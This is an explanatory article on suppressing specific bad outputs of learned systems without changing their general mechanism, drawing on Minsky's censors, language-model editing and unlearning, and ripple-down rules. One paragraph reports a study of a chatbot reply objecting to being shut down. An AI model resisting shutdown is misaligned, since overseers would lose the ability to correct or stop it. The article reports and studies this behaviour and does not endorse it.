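# Suppressing specific bad outputs of a learned system without changing its general mechanism

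## Learned systems, best-match generalisation and where an output can be stopped

A learned system is a computer program, such as a spam detector, face recognition program or chatbot, whose behaviour comes mainly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Learned systems have to handle cases that differ from their examples, and some of the results are wrong or harmful. The makers of a system can change the general method that produces its results, or they can leave the method alone and suppress a particular output, which means stopping it from appearing, whether or not the system could still produce it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued for suppression in 1980, and used the word "censor" for a learned component that recognises a known bad result, or what leads to it, and stops it. Where a censor could sit in a present-day system depends on how the system gets from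 a request to a result.

### Nearest-neighbour matching

Generalisation is the ability to produce sensible results for cases outside the training examples. One of the simplest ways to achieve it is nearest-neighbour classification, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed in 1951. Training only stores the examples. A spam filter, for instance, turns each example email into a list of numbers, such as counts of certain words, and stores the list with a label, "spam" or "not spam". When a new email arrives, the filter turns it into the same kind of list, computes its distance from every stored list and outputs the label of the closest one. A common variant takes the *k* closest examples, where *k* is a small number such as 5, and outputs their most common label.

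Although the method is crude, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the number of stored examples grows without limit, its error rate is at most twice the lowest rate that any classifier could reach. With a limited number of examples, its accuracy depends heavily on how the program measures distance. A genuine warning from a bank may lie closest to a fraudulent message that copied the bank's wording, and the program will then label the warning as spam even though every step worked properly. The owner can correct this by storing the genuine warning with the right label. If the program uses only the single closest example, this correction changes only the labels of emails that lie closer to the new example than to any other stored example.

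A best-match mechanism is any method that handles a new case by finding the stored or learned pattern that fits it best. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, described human thinking this way. In his account, a person in a new situation selects from memory a "frame", a structure that represents a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party, and adapts its details to the facts. The frame includes default assumptions (there will be cake, the present must please the host), which the person replaces when something fits better. If the frame cannot be made to fit, a network linking the frames supplies another. Minsky accepted that matching by partial similarity is uncertain, but defended it by arguing that traditional logic handles approximate solutions badly.

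### Weights, activations and word probabilities

A neural network transforms an input into an output using its weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large network), rather than by searching a list of examples. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, runs the network on training examples, measures the error and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Activations are the numbers the network computes while turning a particular input into an output. The network recomputes them for each request, using the same weights.

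A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and spreads the rest over many thousands of other tokens. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it, for example, to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. Fine-tuning changes weights that also help compute other outputs, so changing one output this way can change others.

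### In what sense a network matches

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a nearest-neighbour search to a trained language model. They ran the model over its own training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, and at each position stored its activations for the preceding text along with the next word. To predict a word in new text, their system found the 1,024 stored positions with the closest activations and mixed the words that had followed there into the model's own probabilities. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. Mixing in a model based on short word sequences instead, which matches on wording, lowered it by only about 0.2. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should be followed by essentially the same words. A search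 over activations can find this similarity, which a search over words would miss.

Ordinary language models do something looser. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, the network computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every position in the text: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions open to it, which in a language model are that position and the earlier ones:

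$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{T}$ contains a score for each pair of query and key, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in each vector, keeps the scores in a workable range. For each query, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. In "Anna dropped the glass and it broke", the query at "it" may match the key at "glass" well, in which case most of what the layer adds at "it" comes from "glass". Unlike a nearest-neighbour program with *k* = 1, attention blends all the candidates and gives better matches more weight.

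The keys in attention come from the text in front of the model. The feed-forward part has a similar form, but its keys and values are weights, fixed since training. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as

$$\text{FF}(x)=f(x\cdot K^{T})\cdot V$$

where *x* is the incoming vector, each row of *K* is a key, each row of *V* is the matching value, and *f* is a simple function that, in the model they studied, sets negative scores to zero. A key that matches *x* strongly adds a large amount of its value to the output.

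To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers they more often concerned meaning, such as passages about television programmes. The values partly complete the patterns. In one illustration, a key responds to descriptions of a period of time that end in "a", and its value favours the next word "while".

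This matching seldom selects a single best match. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer as a whole favoured a word that none of its individual memories favoured. *MemoryLLM* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution. The inputs to these keys shift with context, which makes it hard to pin down what a key stands for, and current models use three weight matrices in this part instead of two. The general reading still holds reasonably well for the newer design. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the newer models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and found the contents of the feed-forward layers about as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into simpler parts. The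 claim that the layers store facts, such as the capital of Canada, is separate and more ambitious, as *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) stresses.

There is also a mathematical argument that trained networks match new cases against their training examples. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, shows that the output *y* for a new case *x* approaches

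$$y=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)+b$$

as the steps of gradient descent become very small. Here the $x_i$ are the training examples, *b* is the output before training, and *K* (now a function, not a matrix of keys) measures similarity. The reasoning is short. Each training example pushes the weights a little at every step, and each push also moves the output for *x*, by an amount that depends on how alike the two cases are in their sensitivity to the weights. Adding up all the pushes from the start of training to the end gives the formula. Two cases therefore count as similar if the same changes to the weights affect both, even when they look nothing alike. The result has limits that matter here. The coefficients $a_i$ depend on *x*, which is not so in an ordinary kernel machine, and Domingos leaves open how far the approximation holds when the steps are larger. The sum also runs over every training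 example, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a handful of them lie behind a given output.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how adding a given text to the training data would change a model's output. They tested a chatbot reply that objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the reply but had little connection to its meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top texts shared few words with the reply but had a common theme of wanting to go on living or operating, and included a science fiction scene with a lonely computer. Influence was spread over many texts. These estimates call for some caution. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and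 colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without particular grammatical patterns and facts, and found that the texts flagged as influential were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact in question.

Some evidence counts against the idea of stored examples altogether, at least early in training. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained very small transformers on an invented grammar and held back some of the valid sentences. At first the models came to treat familiar and held-back sentences alike, as if they had learned the categories of the grammar. Later, the larger models began to favour the sentences they had trained on, and their predictions for the held-back ones got worse. A category is still a learned pattern that a new case can fit, so "best match" remains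 a usable description of a network if the patterns can be abstract and many can act at once. But a bad output usually has no single stored item behind it that an engineer could relabel, as the owner of the email program could.

### From a request to an output

Suppose a web page in a model's training data gave the home telephone number of Jane Roe, a private person, and a user now asks the model for it. The program splits the request into tokens and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass up through the layers, where attention moves information between positions and the feed-forward parts add the values of whichever keys match. The model uses the last vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, perhaps the first digits of the number, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In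 the model that Geva and colleagues studied, roughly a third of predictions were already settled in the bottom few layers.

Engineers can step in at six points.

- At the input, they can reject the request before the model receives it, or add text to it, such as an instruction to keep the number confidential.
- Among the activations, they can change the vectors while the model runs, for example by pushing those related to Jane Roe's number towards random values.
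- In the weights, they can make a lasting change, for example by fine-tuning the model to produce a refusal, which is a reply of its own that declines the request.
- At the word probabilities, they can lower the scores of the digits that would continue the number before the program picks a token.
- Once the text is finished, they can check it for the number and withhold it.
- In the training data, they can delete the web page and train a new model on what is left.

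*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to make language models forget, describes methods that act on the input, the internal vectors, the weights and the output scores. Three terms are common for such corrections. A filter is a component outside the model that blocks some inputs or outputs. Model editing makes a small, computed change, usually to the weights, to alter what a model produces about one thing. Unlearning, in the strict sense, makes a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, though many people also use the word for making a model unable or unwilling to show certain knowledge.

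### Four measures of a correction

Whatever the method, engineers can judge a correction partly by whether it stops the bad output. The question that once produced Jane Roe's number should no longer do so. The correction should also hold when the user rewords the request, asks in another language or invites the model to complete the sentence "You can ring Jane Roe at home on". How far it should extend depends on its scope, the set of cases its makers want it to cover.

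The third measure is locality, or how much behaviour outside the scope stays the same. A model that no longer gives out Jane Roe's number should still give the number of the local hospital. Ye and colleagues measure this with a test called RAVEL. Its causality score is the probability that an edit changes the intended attribute, and its isolation score is the probability that all other attributes stay the same. For example, a model edited to name a different capital for Japan should still place Japan in Asia.

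Finally, a correction should preserve general ability, so that the model writes, translates and calculates as well as before. Ren and colleagues use "utility" for a model's performance on everything outside the data to be forgotten, which includes both general ability and locality. Testing the two separately is useful because a model can still give the hospital's number correctly after becoming worse at arithmetic. Tests of blocking alone cannot distinguish a good correction from a useless one, since a system that returned a blank page to every request would never reveal Jane Roe's number.

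## Minsky's argument for suppressing bad results instead of altering the method

Minsky (1980) made his case for suppression in an essay about jokes, *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*. Sigmund Freud had argued in 1905 that "censors" in the mind keep forbidden wishes from becoming conscious, and that jokes give pleasure by getting past them. Minsky extended this idea from forbidden wishes to faulty reasoning. He argued that common-sense reasoning often goes wrong and that nobody can repair it once and for all, so each person has to learn to avoid its most common failures.

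In one of his examples, a child may reason that ten is almost eleven, eleven is almost twelve, and so on, and conclude that ten is almost a hundred. The rule behind each step (if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C) is useful, and the child has no better one. So the child keeps the rule and learns not to apply it more than a few times in a row. Minsky suggested that people may collect millions of such prohibitions, and that these could make up a large part of what they know.

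### The passage on "best fit"

Minsky makes the argument about general methods in a discussion of analogy, where he contrasts two kinds of error. In the first, a particular frame fails, as when a person mistakes a large window for a door. Following a proposal in Patrick Winston's 1970 thesis, Minsky suggests that the mind then adds a pointer from the door frame to the window frame, with a description of the circumstances in which "door" was wrong. He calls this an additive repair because it adds a link and leaves everything else unchanged.

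At other times no particular frame comes to mind, and the mind falls back on a general method, such as comparing the situation with a large class of frames and selecting the one that "best fits". This works much better than chance, but sometimes gives a result that does more harm than good. Minsky held that "it hardly ever pays to alter a general mechanism to correct a particular bug", because almost any change to a best-match mechanism for the sake of one instance would make it less useful in general. The mind instead has to remember the bad result and suppress it when it comes up again.

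He illustrated this with a child who wants a sibling's toy. The child first tries to seize it, which is the most general way to get things. Once the parents make sure the child censors this action, the child can find other ways to get the toy. But a child who learned a general rule against taking things it wants would become helpless.

The argument depends on four premises:

- The general method is useful on the whole.
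- Almost any change made to it for the sake of one bad case lowers that usefulness.
- A censor can recognise the bad case, or what leads to it, when it returns.
- Other options remain after the censor has blocked the bad result.

In *Humor and Censorship*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky defended the assumption that the method is useful. He wrote that people who keep to cautious, logical reasoning make fewer mistakes but discover fewer new ideas than people who use analogies, which are often defective.

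### A worked example

A small nearest-neighbour program shows how the two remedies differ. It stores two cases, A at (0, 0) and B at (3, 2), and matches a query to the case with the smaller squared distance, the sum of the squared differences in the two features. The query *u* = (1, 2) should match A, but its squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5 from A and 4 + 0 = 4 from B, so the program picks B.

The owner could alter the method by halving the weight of the second feature. The squared distance from *u* to A then falls to 1 + 2 = 3, while the squared distance to B stays at 4, so the program correctly picks A. But the program used to match another query, *v* = (2, 0), correctly with A, because its squared distance was 4 from A and 5 from B. After the change, its squared distance from B falls to 1 + 2 = 3 while that from A stays at 4, so the program wrongly picks B.

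Changing the weights would not help. If the features have weights *p* and *q*, then *u* is at distance *p* + 4*q* from A and 4*p* from B, while *v* is at distance 4*p* from A and *p* + 4*q* from B. Any weights that move *u* to A therefore also move *v* to B.

Alternatively, the owner could leave the distances alone and add a censor that forbids B for any query within 0.5 of *u*. The program then takes the next best match, A. This corrects the result for *u* and doesn't affect *v*, which is about 2.2 away. But a near-copy of *u* at (1, 2.6), which should also match A, is 0.6 away, so the censor doesn't apply. The near-copy still matches B, at 4.36 against 7.76 for A. A radius of 1 would cover the near-copy, but it would also cover (2, 2), which is exactly 1 away from *u* and should match B.

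| Query | Right match | Original program | Second feature halved | Censor, radius 0.5 | Censor, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = (1, 2) | A | B (wrong) | A | A | A |
| *v* = (2, 0) | A | A | B (wrong) | A | A |
| (1, 2.6) | A | B (wrong) | B (wrong) | B (wrong) | A |
| (2, 2) | B | B | B | B | A (wrong) |

The small censor lets through a bad output that the correction ought to cover (under-suppression), while the large one blocks an acceptable output (over-suppression). A radius of 0.7 would get all four queries right, but the owner could choose it only after learning where the near-copy and (2, 2) lie. If there were also a proper match for B at (1.5, 2), closer to *u* than the near-copy is, no single circle centered on *u* would work.

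The censor still has one clear advantage, because it cannot affect any query outside its circle. Halving the weight, by contrast, rotates the boundary between A and B around their midpoint, which changes the result in two wedges that widen without limit.

Although Minsky reserved additive repairs for particular frames, the owner could also make one here by storing *u* with A's label, as with the genuine bank warning in the spam filter. This fixes both *u* and the near-copy, but the system no longer gives B's label to any query whose first feature is below 2. The owner must also know the right answer for *u*, whereas a censor requires only knowing that a particular answer is wrong.

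### Why one change can damage many results

In *The Exception Principle*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky turned the claim into a rule of thumb: "It rarely pays to tamper with a rule that nearly always works." He wrote that it is better to leave the rule alone and add specific exceptions. Children who have learned that birds can fly should keep that rule when they hear about penguins and ostriches. Trying to write every exception into the rule would ruin it, since birds also cannot fly when they are dead, caged or stuck in cement. An exception can be very narrow. In Minsky's example in *Exceptions to Logic*, a person who learns that a dog called Rover has no tail changes the frame for Rover and still expects other dogs to have tails.

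According to the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, the reason for the principle is that changing a foundation causes more disruption the more one has built on it. Minsky developed this point in *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, a section of his later book *The Emotion Machine* (2006). When a part of the mind works well, other parts come to depend on it, and changing it may damage them. He therefore opposed the idea that a brain should break the connections behind a mistake, since other behaviour may rely on them.

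Minsky (1994), in *Negative Expertise*, offered a related argument from evolution. Most mutations are harmful because animals are already close to a local peak, where most small changes make things worse. If a well-trained method is also close to a peak, most changes to it will do harm. The harm may be slight, however, because a smooth peak is almost level near the top. How much harm a correction does depends on how large a change it needs. In the worked example, any weight below 0.75 on the second feature sends *u* to A. A weight just below 0.75 still gets *v* wrong, but it changes far fewer other results than a weight of 0.5 does.

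Minsky offered no measurements for this argument. In a note to the 1980 essay, he recommended testing theories of mind by building parts of them into computer programs, but Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) found that few people had tried to implement much of Minsky's theory. In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky pointed out that knowledge about what not to do is hard to study experimentally because it never appears in behaviour.

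Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel (1999), in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, measured the effect of altering a best-match mechanism to get rid of bad matches. They used a nearest-neighbour program for four language tasks, such as working out pronunciation from spelling, and deleted stored cases that looked misleading. These included poor predictors, which tended to have a different label from the cases they lay closest to. Deleting 1% of the cases significantly lowered accuracy in pronunciation and in labelling parts of speech. In marking noun phrases, they could delete up to 30% of the poor predictors without a significant loss. Deletion was meant to raise accuracy, but it did not do so in any of the tasks. These results support Minsky only indirectly, because even 1% of the pronunciation cases came to thousands, and nobody had chosen them to correct one particular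 error.

Neural networks carry a similar risk because their outputs share weights, and training on one new thing alone can do severe damage. *EPS mid-career prize* (2024), an account of how people learn words, describes a network trained to recognise spoken words. If it then trained on just one new word, the rapid changes to its weights would overwrite other words. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025) reports that such overwriting can be worse when the new task resembles the old one, because the network adapts its existing internal patterns instead of forming new ones. This is a problem for corrections, since a harmful output often closely resembles acceptable ones. But this work concerns whole tasks learned one after another, and it does not settle how much damage a carefully limited correction would do.

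### Censors that act late and censors that act early

The 1980 essay describes two kinds of censor. A late censor stops a bad idea once it is present. An early censor detects the idea's precursors, the states of mind that tend to come before it, and prevents the idea from arising. Minsky thought that late censors were easier to begin building, since they only have to respond to the bad idea itself. An early censor needs a short-term memory of what has just happened and a long-term memory for what it has learned, which may grow large because one bad idea can have many precursors. But an early censor makes it easier to see what to do next, because a precursor usually leads to several options and blocking one leaves the others open.

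In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky gave the two kinds of agent separate names. He called those that act late "suppressors", which force a person to stop and think of an alternative. He kept the older word "censors" for those that act early, which can redirect thought without any loss of time. He also described a limit to how early censors can usefully act. The further back a censor reaches, the more paths lead to the unwanted state, and the memory needed to block every wrong turn grows exponentially. Minsky concluded that nobody can solve a complex problem only by knowing what might go wrong, without also having "some positive plan".

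Both kinds have counterparts in language models. A program that searches a finished reply for Jane Roe's telephone number acts late, after the model has produced the number. A program that checks the user's request, or the model's activations as it runs, acts early. Acting early leaves time to produce a different reply, but the program has to recognise the many requests that could lead to the number.

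To explain how one part of a mind could censor another, Minsky imagined a brain in two parts. The A-brain receives information from the outside world and acts on it. The B-brain receives inputs only from the A-brain and sends its outputs only there. In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky listed simple rules for such a B-brain. If the A-brain seems to be repeating itself, the B-brain should make it try something else, and if the A-brain asks "why" more than three times in a row, the B-brain should hand control to another part.

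These rules work even if the B-brain doesn't understand what A's activity is about, much as a management consultant can help a company without knowing every detail of its trade. But this ignorance can also cause mistakes, and *B-Brains* gives the example of a person adding a long column of numbers. The B-brain mistakes the task for a pointless loop and interrupts it, making the person bored and unable to concentrate. Minsky also warned that the whole system might become unstable if the two parts monitored each other too closely.

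Fradkin and Eldar (2022), in *If you don't let it in, you don't have to get it out*, tested whether people stop unwanted thoughts before or after they come to mind. They showed 80 people 60 cue words, such as "table", five times each, and asked for an associated word every time. Half of the participants lost a bonus whenever they repeated an earlier answer to the same cue. These people slowed down more than the other group, which suggests that they thought of the old answer, rejected it and searched again. If they had kept old answers from coming to mind, they should have had fewer words to choose from and answered faster. Using a statistical model of their response times, Fradkin and Eldar estimated that they rejected a repeated word with a probability of about 0.7.

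Participants also did some prevention. A word they had just rejected did not come straight back, and they held down much of the extra strength that a word normally gains from recent use, although they could not make it weaker than it was originally. People therefore seem to rely mainly on the late kind of censor for word associations, while Minsky emphasized the early kind. However, the experiment lasted only about an hour, and Minsky was describing censors that people build over a lifetime.

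### Several errors with one cause

A serious objection to the argument is that one fault in the method may cause several bad results. Suppose that *v* in the worked example really belonged with B. The original program would then get both *u* and *v* wrong because it gives the second feature too much weight, and halving that weight would correct both. An owner who used censors would need one for each query, and the program would still make the same mistake on other queries.

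Minsky allowed that the general mechanism might itself be at fault. His 1980 essay quotes a patient with schizophrenia who saw a penny, remarked that copper is a conductor, and then had to run to a street car to speak to the conductor. Minsky suggested that the patient's suppressors of bad analogies might have failed, or that the general mechanism for finding analogies might have become overactive. The patient's behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right. In *The Exception Principle* he also accepted that scientists have to explain every exception, even if that means giving up a convenient rule, and an engineer looking for the cause of an error is in much the same position.

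The best reply is that engineers can use a censor and still diagnose the fault. The censor can stop the harm at once, and a record of the blocked cases helps engineers find what they have in common. In *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, Minsky objected to breaking connections partly because it destroys the chance to understand what went wrong. His claim also applies only to a "particular" bug, and an error that recurs in many forms is no longer particular. This limit answers the objection but makes the principle harder to apply, because Minsky gave no way to tell how many similar errors make a general fault.

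### The growing list of exceptions

Even if each error has its own cause, there may be too many of them. Storing exceptions separately keeps the rule about birds short, but it does not reduce the number of reasons a bird might be unable to fly. A large collection of censors also creates problems. In *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, an imaginary student objects that someone whose critics prevented every mistake would hardly ever have a new idea. Minsky agreed that some experts have learned so many ways for a project to fail that they find it hard to explore anything new. In *Censors* he added that people sometimes have to suppress their own censors, for instance when sketching a long-range plan.

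Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, is more optimistic. Cheng argues that people's preferences depend on context in endless ways, but errors are discrete, and developers could in principle list them all. Each new prohibition removes some possible replies and never restores one removed earlier. Cheng claims that after enough prohibitions, almost any remaining reply will be acceptable. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments.

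The argument's weak point is the assumption that prohibitions form a finite list and do not depend on context. One of Cheng's examples is a ban on revealing private information. Whether a telephone number is private depends on whose it is and who is asking, so this prohibition covers an open-ended set of cases. Cheng also accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions.

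A better reply to the worry about numbers is that one censor can cover many cases. Minsky suggested that a child who learns not to repeat the "near" argument too often may later realise that the same caution applies to other kinds of inference. Real exceptions also tend to cluster. Daelemans and colleagues attributed much of the harm from deleting exceptions to the fact that exceptions in language come in small groups of similar cases, so storing one helps with the others. Where exceptions cluster, the list of censors can grow much more slowly than the number of errors, by an amount that depends on how widely each censor can safely apply.

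### Recognition as a second matching problem

A censor must match new cases against the old bad case, and this matching can go wrong just as the original method did. In the worked example, the owner had to choose the radius of a circle instead of the feature weights, and neither radius gave the right result for all four queries. Daelemans and colleagues could not reliably separate useful exceptions from errors in their language data, and their attempts to remove the errors also removed useful cases.

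There are two good answers to this objection. One is that the censor's task can be much easier than the general method's. The censor only has to recognise one result, and it can use features that the general method does not. A program can find an exact telephone number in a reply without understanding language, just as a B-brain can notice a loop without knowing what the A-brain is thinking about. This advantage shrinks when the bad output has no fixed form, as when a model spells the number out in words or gives a false account of Jane Roe's life.

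The other answer is that a censor's mistakes stay inside the region it covers. Even the large circle in the worked example can spoil only results within a distance of 1 from *u*, while a change to the weights can spoil results arbitrarily far away. A censor may therefore be safer even when it recognises cases no better than the original method does. But this holds only if the region is small, and a region that covers every possible wording of a request may not be.

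### What is left after a block

Minsky assumed that blocking one option leaves others, but said little about whether they would be better. A child who is not allowed to seize the toy might ask for it, offer a trade, or wait for a sibling to leave the room and then take it. In the worked example, the censor gives the right result because the next best match for *u* happens to be A. If the program had also stored a third case, C, at (1, 4.1), the next best match would be C, with a squared distance of 4.41 against 5 for A, and the program would replace one wrong answer with another. AI safety researchers call a version of this problem the nearest unblocked strategy.

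In Minsky's defence, the owner can add another censor if the new result is also bad. This works when errors do little harm and there are few bad alternatives. The defence is weak when a single further error could do serious harm. Minsky's remark that a complex problem calls for a positive plan suggests that he saw this difficulty.

Many systems can also fall back on giving no result, which a pure best-match mechanism can't do because something always fits best. A spam detector can pass a doubtful email to a person, and a chatbot can decline to give out Jane Roe's number. Whether this is a good fallback depends on the consequences of doing nothing. Declining is harmless when a stranger wants a private number, but it can be dangerous when someone urgently needs to know whether two medicines are safe together.

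## Exceptions and patches in rule-based systems, software and neural networks

Programmers also have to choose between changing a method and stopping its bad results. A patch rewrites the faulty code. An exception handler leaves that code unchanged, catches a failure when it happens and substitutes another action. A filter checks a program's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them.

### What each correction guarantees

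Suppose a hospital program averages each patient's temperature readings by dividing their sum by their count. If a patient has no readings, the program tries to divide by zero and stops. A careless programmer might patch this by starting the count at one instead of zero. The program would then keep running, but it would divide every sum by one more than the number of readings, so a patient with four readings of 37 °C would get an average of 29.6 °C. A better patch would test for an empty list first. With either patch, the program is certain to behave as before only on inputs it handles without using the changed code or its results, so the programmer has to check the others.

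An exception handler could catch the division error and print "no readings". It does nothing when no error occurs, so every patient with readings gets the same average as before. But a handler can only respond to failures that the program detects. If someone sets a thermometer to Fahrenheit and it sends a reading of 98.6, the calculation runs normally and the handler never runs. A handler that catches too many kinds of error may also print "no readings" when the patient's file is damaged.

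A filter could withhold any average outside the range from 30 to 45 °C. Averages inside the range would pass unchanged, but some of them could still be wrong. One Fahrenheit reading of 98.6 averaged with nine correct Celsius readings of 37 gives 43.2, which passes. The filter would also withhold a correct result of 28 °C from a patient with severe hypothermia. Minsky's late censor resembles a filter combined with an exception handler, since it detects a bad result and then allows another to replace it.

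A programmer can usually trace a failure to a line of code, read what that line is for, and search for the other parts of the program that use it. An engineer can print out every weight of a neural network, but nobody chose the individual weights for a purpose. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that changing a single weight can affect a network's output across its entire input space.

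### Ripple-down rules

Corrections can be difficult even when a system's rules are readable. GARVAN-ES1 was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. From 1984 it interpreted about 6,000 thyroid tests a year in Sydney, and it grew to about 650 rules. Gaines and Compton explain in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that a small change to one rule in such a system can have large effects through its interactions with others. Paul Compton and R. Jansen developed ripple-down rules in the late 1980s to avoid this problem. Compton writes in *Ripple Down Rules* that the aim is to correct a system without degrading what it could already do.

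Each rule has conditions and a conclusion, and may have exceptions attached to it. When a case meets a rule's conditions, the program tests the exceptions before it accepts the conclusion, and the exceptions may have exceptions of their own. The last rule that the case satisfies decides the result. If an expert sees that the result is wrong, the correction takes four steps:

1. The program finds the rule that produced the wrong conclusion.
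2. It shows the expert the new case beside the stored case that prompted that rule, known as its cornerstone case.
3. The expert chooses one or more features that distinguish the new case from the stored one.
4. The program makes these features the conditions of a new rule, attaches it as an exception to the rule that went wrong, and stores the new case with it.

Gaines and Compton give an example from the thyroid system, which numbered its diagnoses. The first rule gives diagnosis 32 if two measures of thyroid hormone, T3 and FTI, are low. An exception to this rule gives diagnosis 11 if TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high. The patients below are their cases 2, 25 and 41, all with low T3 and FTI.

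| Patient | TSH | Recorded as sick | Right diagnosis | With two rules | With the third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | normal | yes | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| B | high | no | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| C | high | yes | 15 | 11 (wrong) | 15 |

Patient C gets the wrong diagnosis from the TSH rule, whose cornerstone case is patient B. C differs from B in three relevant ways, and the expert chose one of them, that C was sick. The third rule therefore gives diagnosis 15 to sick patients, but only as an exception to the TSH rule. Patient A is also sick but has normal TSH, so A never reaches the new rule. If the expert had instead edited the TSH rule to exclude sick patients, patient C would have fallen back to diagnosis 32, which is also wrong.

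Because of this structure, a new rule can change conclusions only for cases that would otherwise have fallen under one particular rule. Among those cases, the method protects only the stored ones. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, acknowledge that this is "not total validation". A later patient with high TSH who is sick but should have diagnosis 11 would now get 15. The expert could reduce this risk by requiring all three differences, but the rule would then miss more of the patients who need diagnosis 15, a trade-off much like the one in choosing the radius of a censor.

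A later version of the method allows several conclusions at once and includes a closer counterpart to Minsky's censor, a "stopping" rule that blocks a conclusion without supplying another. Preston, Compton and colleagues demonstrate it in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* with a program that gives advice about the weather. The program recommends a raincoat because rainfall is high, but the user thinks the day is too hot for one. The user adds a stopping rule that blocks the raincoat in hot weather, then separate rules that recommend shorts and an umbrella. In this version, many stored cases may reach a new rule, so the expert has to add conditions until the rule excludes all those with a different conclusion. Experts usually managed this after looking at two or three cases.

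### Ripple-down rules in use

The best-known early system was PEIRS, which added comments to laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 until the mid-1990s. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, it began routine use with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, while the register *Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use* puts the total at over 2,300. A pathologist wrote the rules without a programmer's help. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day. A pathologist checked the comments, but neither account gives an error rate. The system went out of use when the hospital installed new software that could not exchange cases with it.

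*Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Kang, Preston and Compton, tested accuracy in simulations using records of thyroid tests and positions from chess and noughts and crosses. A program went through up to 75% of the cases in each set and added rules whenever it made a mistake, with another program playing the expert. On the remaining cases, its error rate was similar to that of a learning program that built its rules from all the earlier cases at once, though the learning program did slightly better once it had seen many cases. The comparison somewhat favours the program that added exceptions, because its simulated expert drew on the whole data set, including the test cases.

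Later commercial systems suggest that a growing list of exceptions can stay manageable. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that the largest collection used by customers of Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that grew out of PEIRS, has about 16,000 rules. In another collection, which reached 3,000 rules over eight years, users spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in later years. However, these hours cover only the errors that someone noticed, and according to the company, over 80% of its customers' patient-specific reports go out without a person checking them.

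### Abstaining when unsure

A program can help people find unnoticed errors by warning them when it may be wrong. Compton and colleagues' program gave a warning whenever a case contained a value that had not appeared in earlier cases following the same sequence of rules. When they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the program warned about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. In a larger study with simulated experts, it missed some errors.

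In machine learning, a classifier that can decline to answer has a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Chow's rule compares the expected cost of each choice. Suppose a spam detector estimates that an email is spam with probability *p*. If a wrong label costs 1, labelling the email as spam has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and labelling it as genuine has an expected cost of *p*. If passing the email to a person costs *c*, which must be less than 0.5 for this to be worthwhile, the cheapest choice is:

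$$\text{spam if } p>1-c,\qquad \text{genuine if } p<c,\qquad \text{abstain otherwise}$$

With a penalty of 0.2 for asking a person, the detector labels an email as spam when *p* is above 0.8 and as genuine when *p* is below 0.2. Otherwise, it asks a person.

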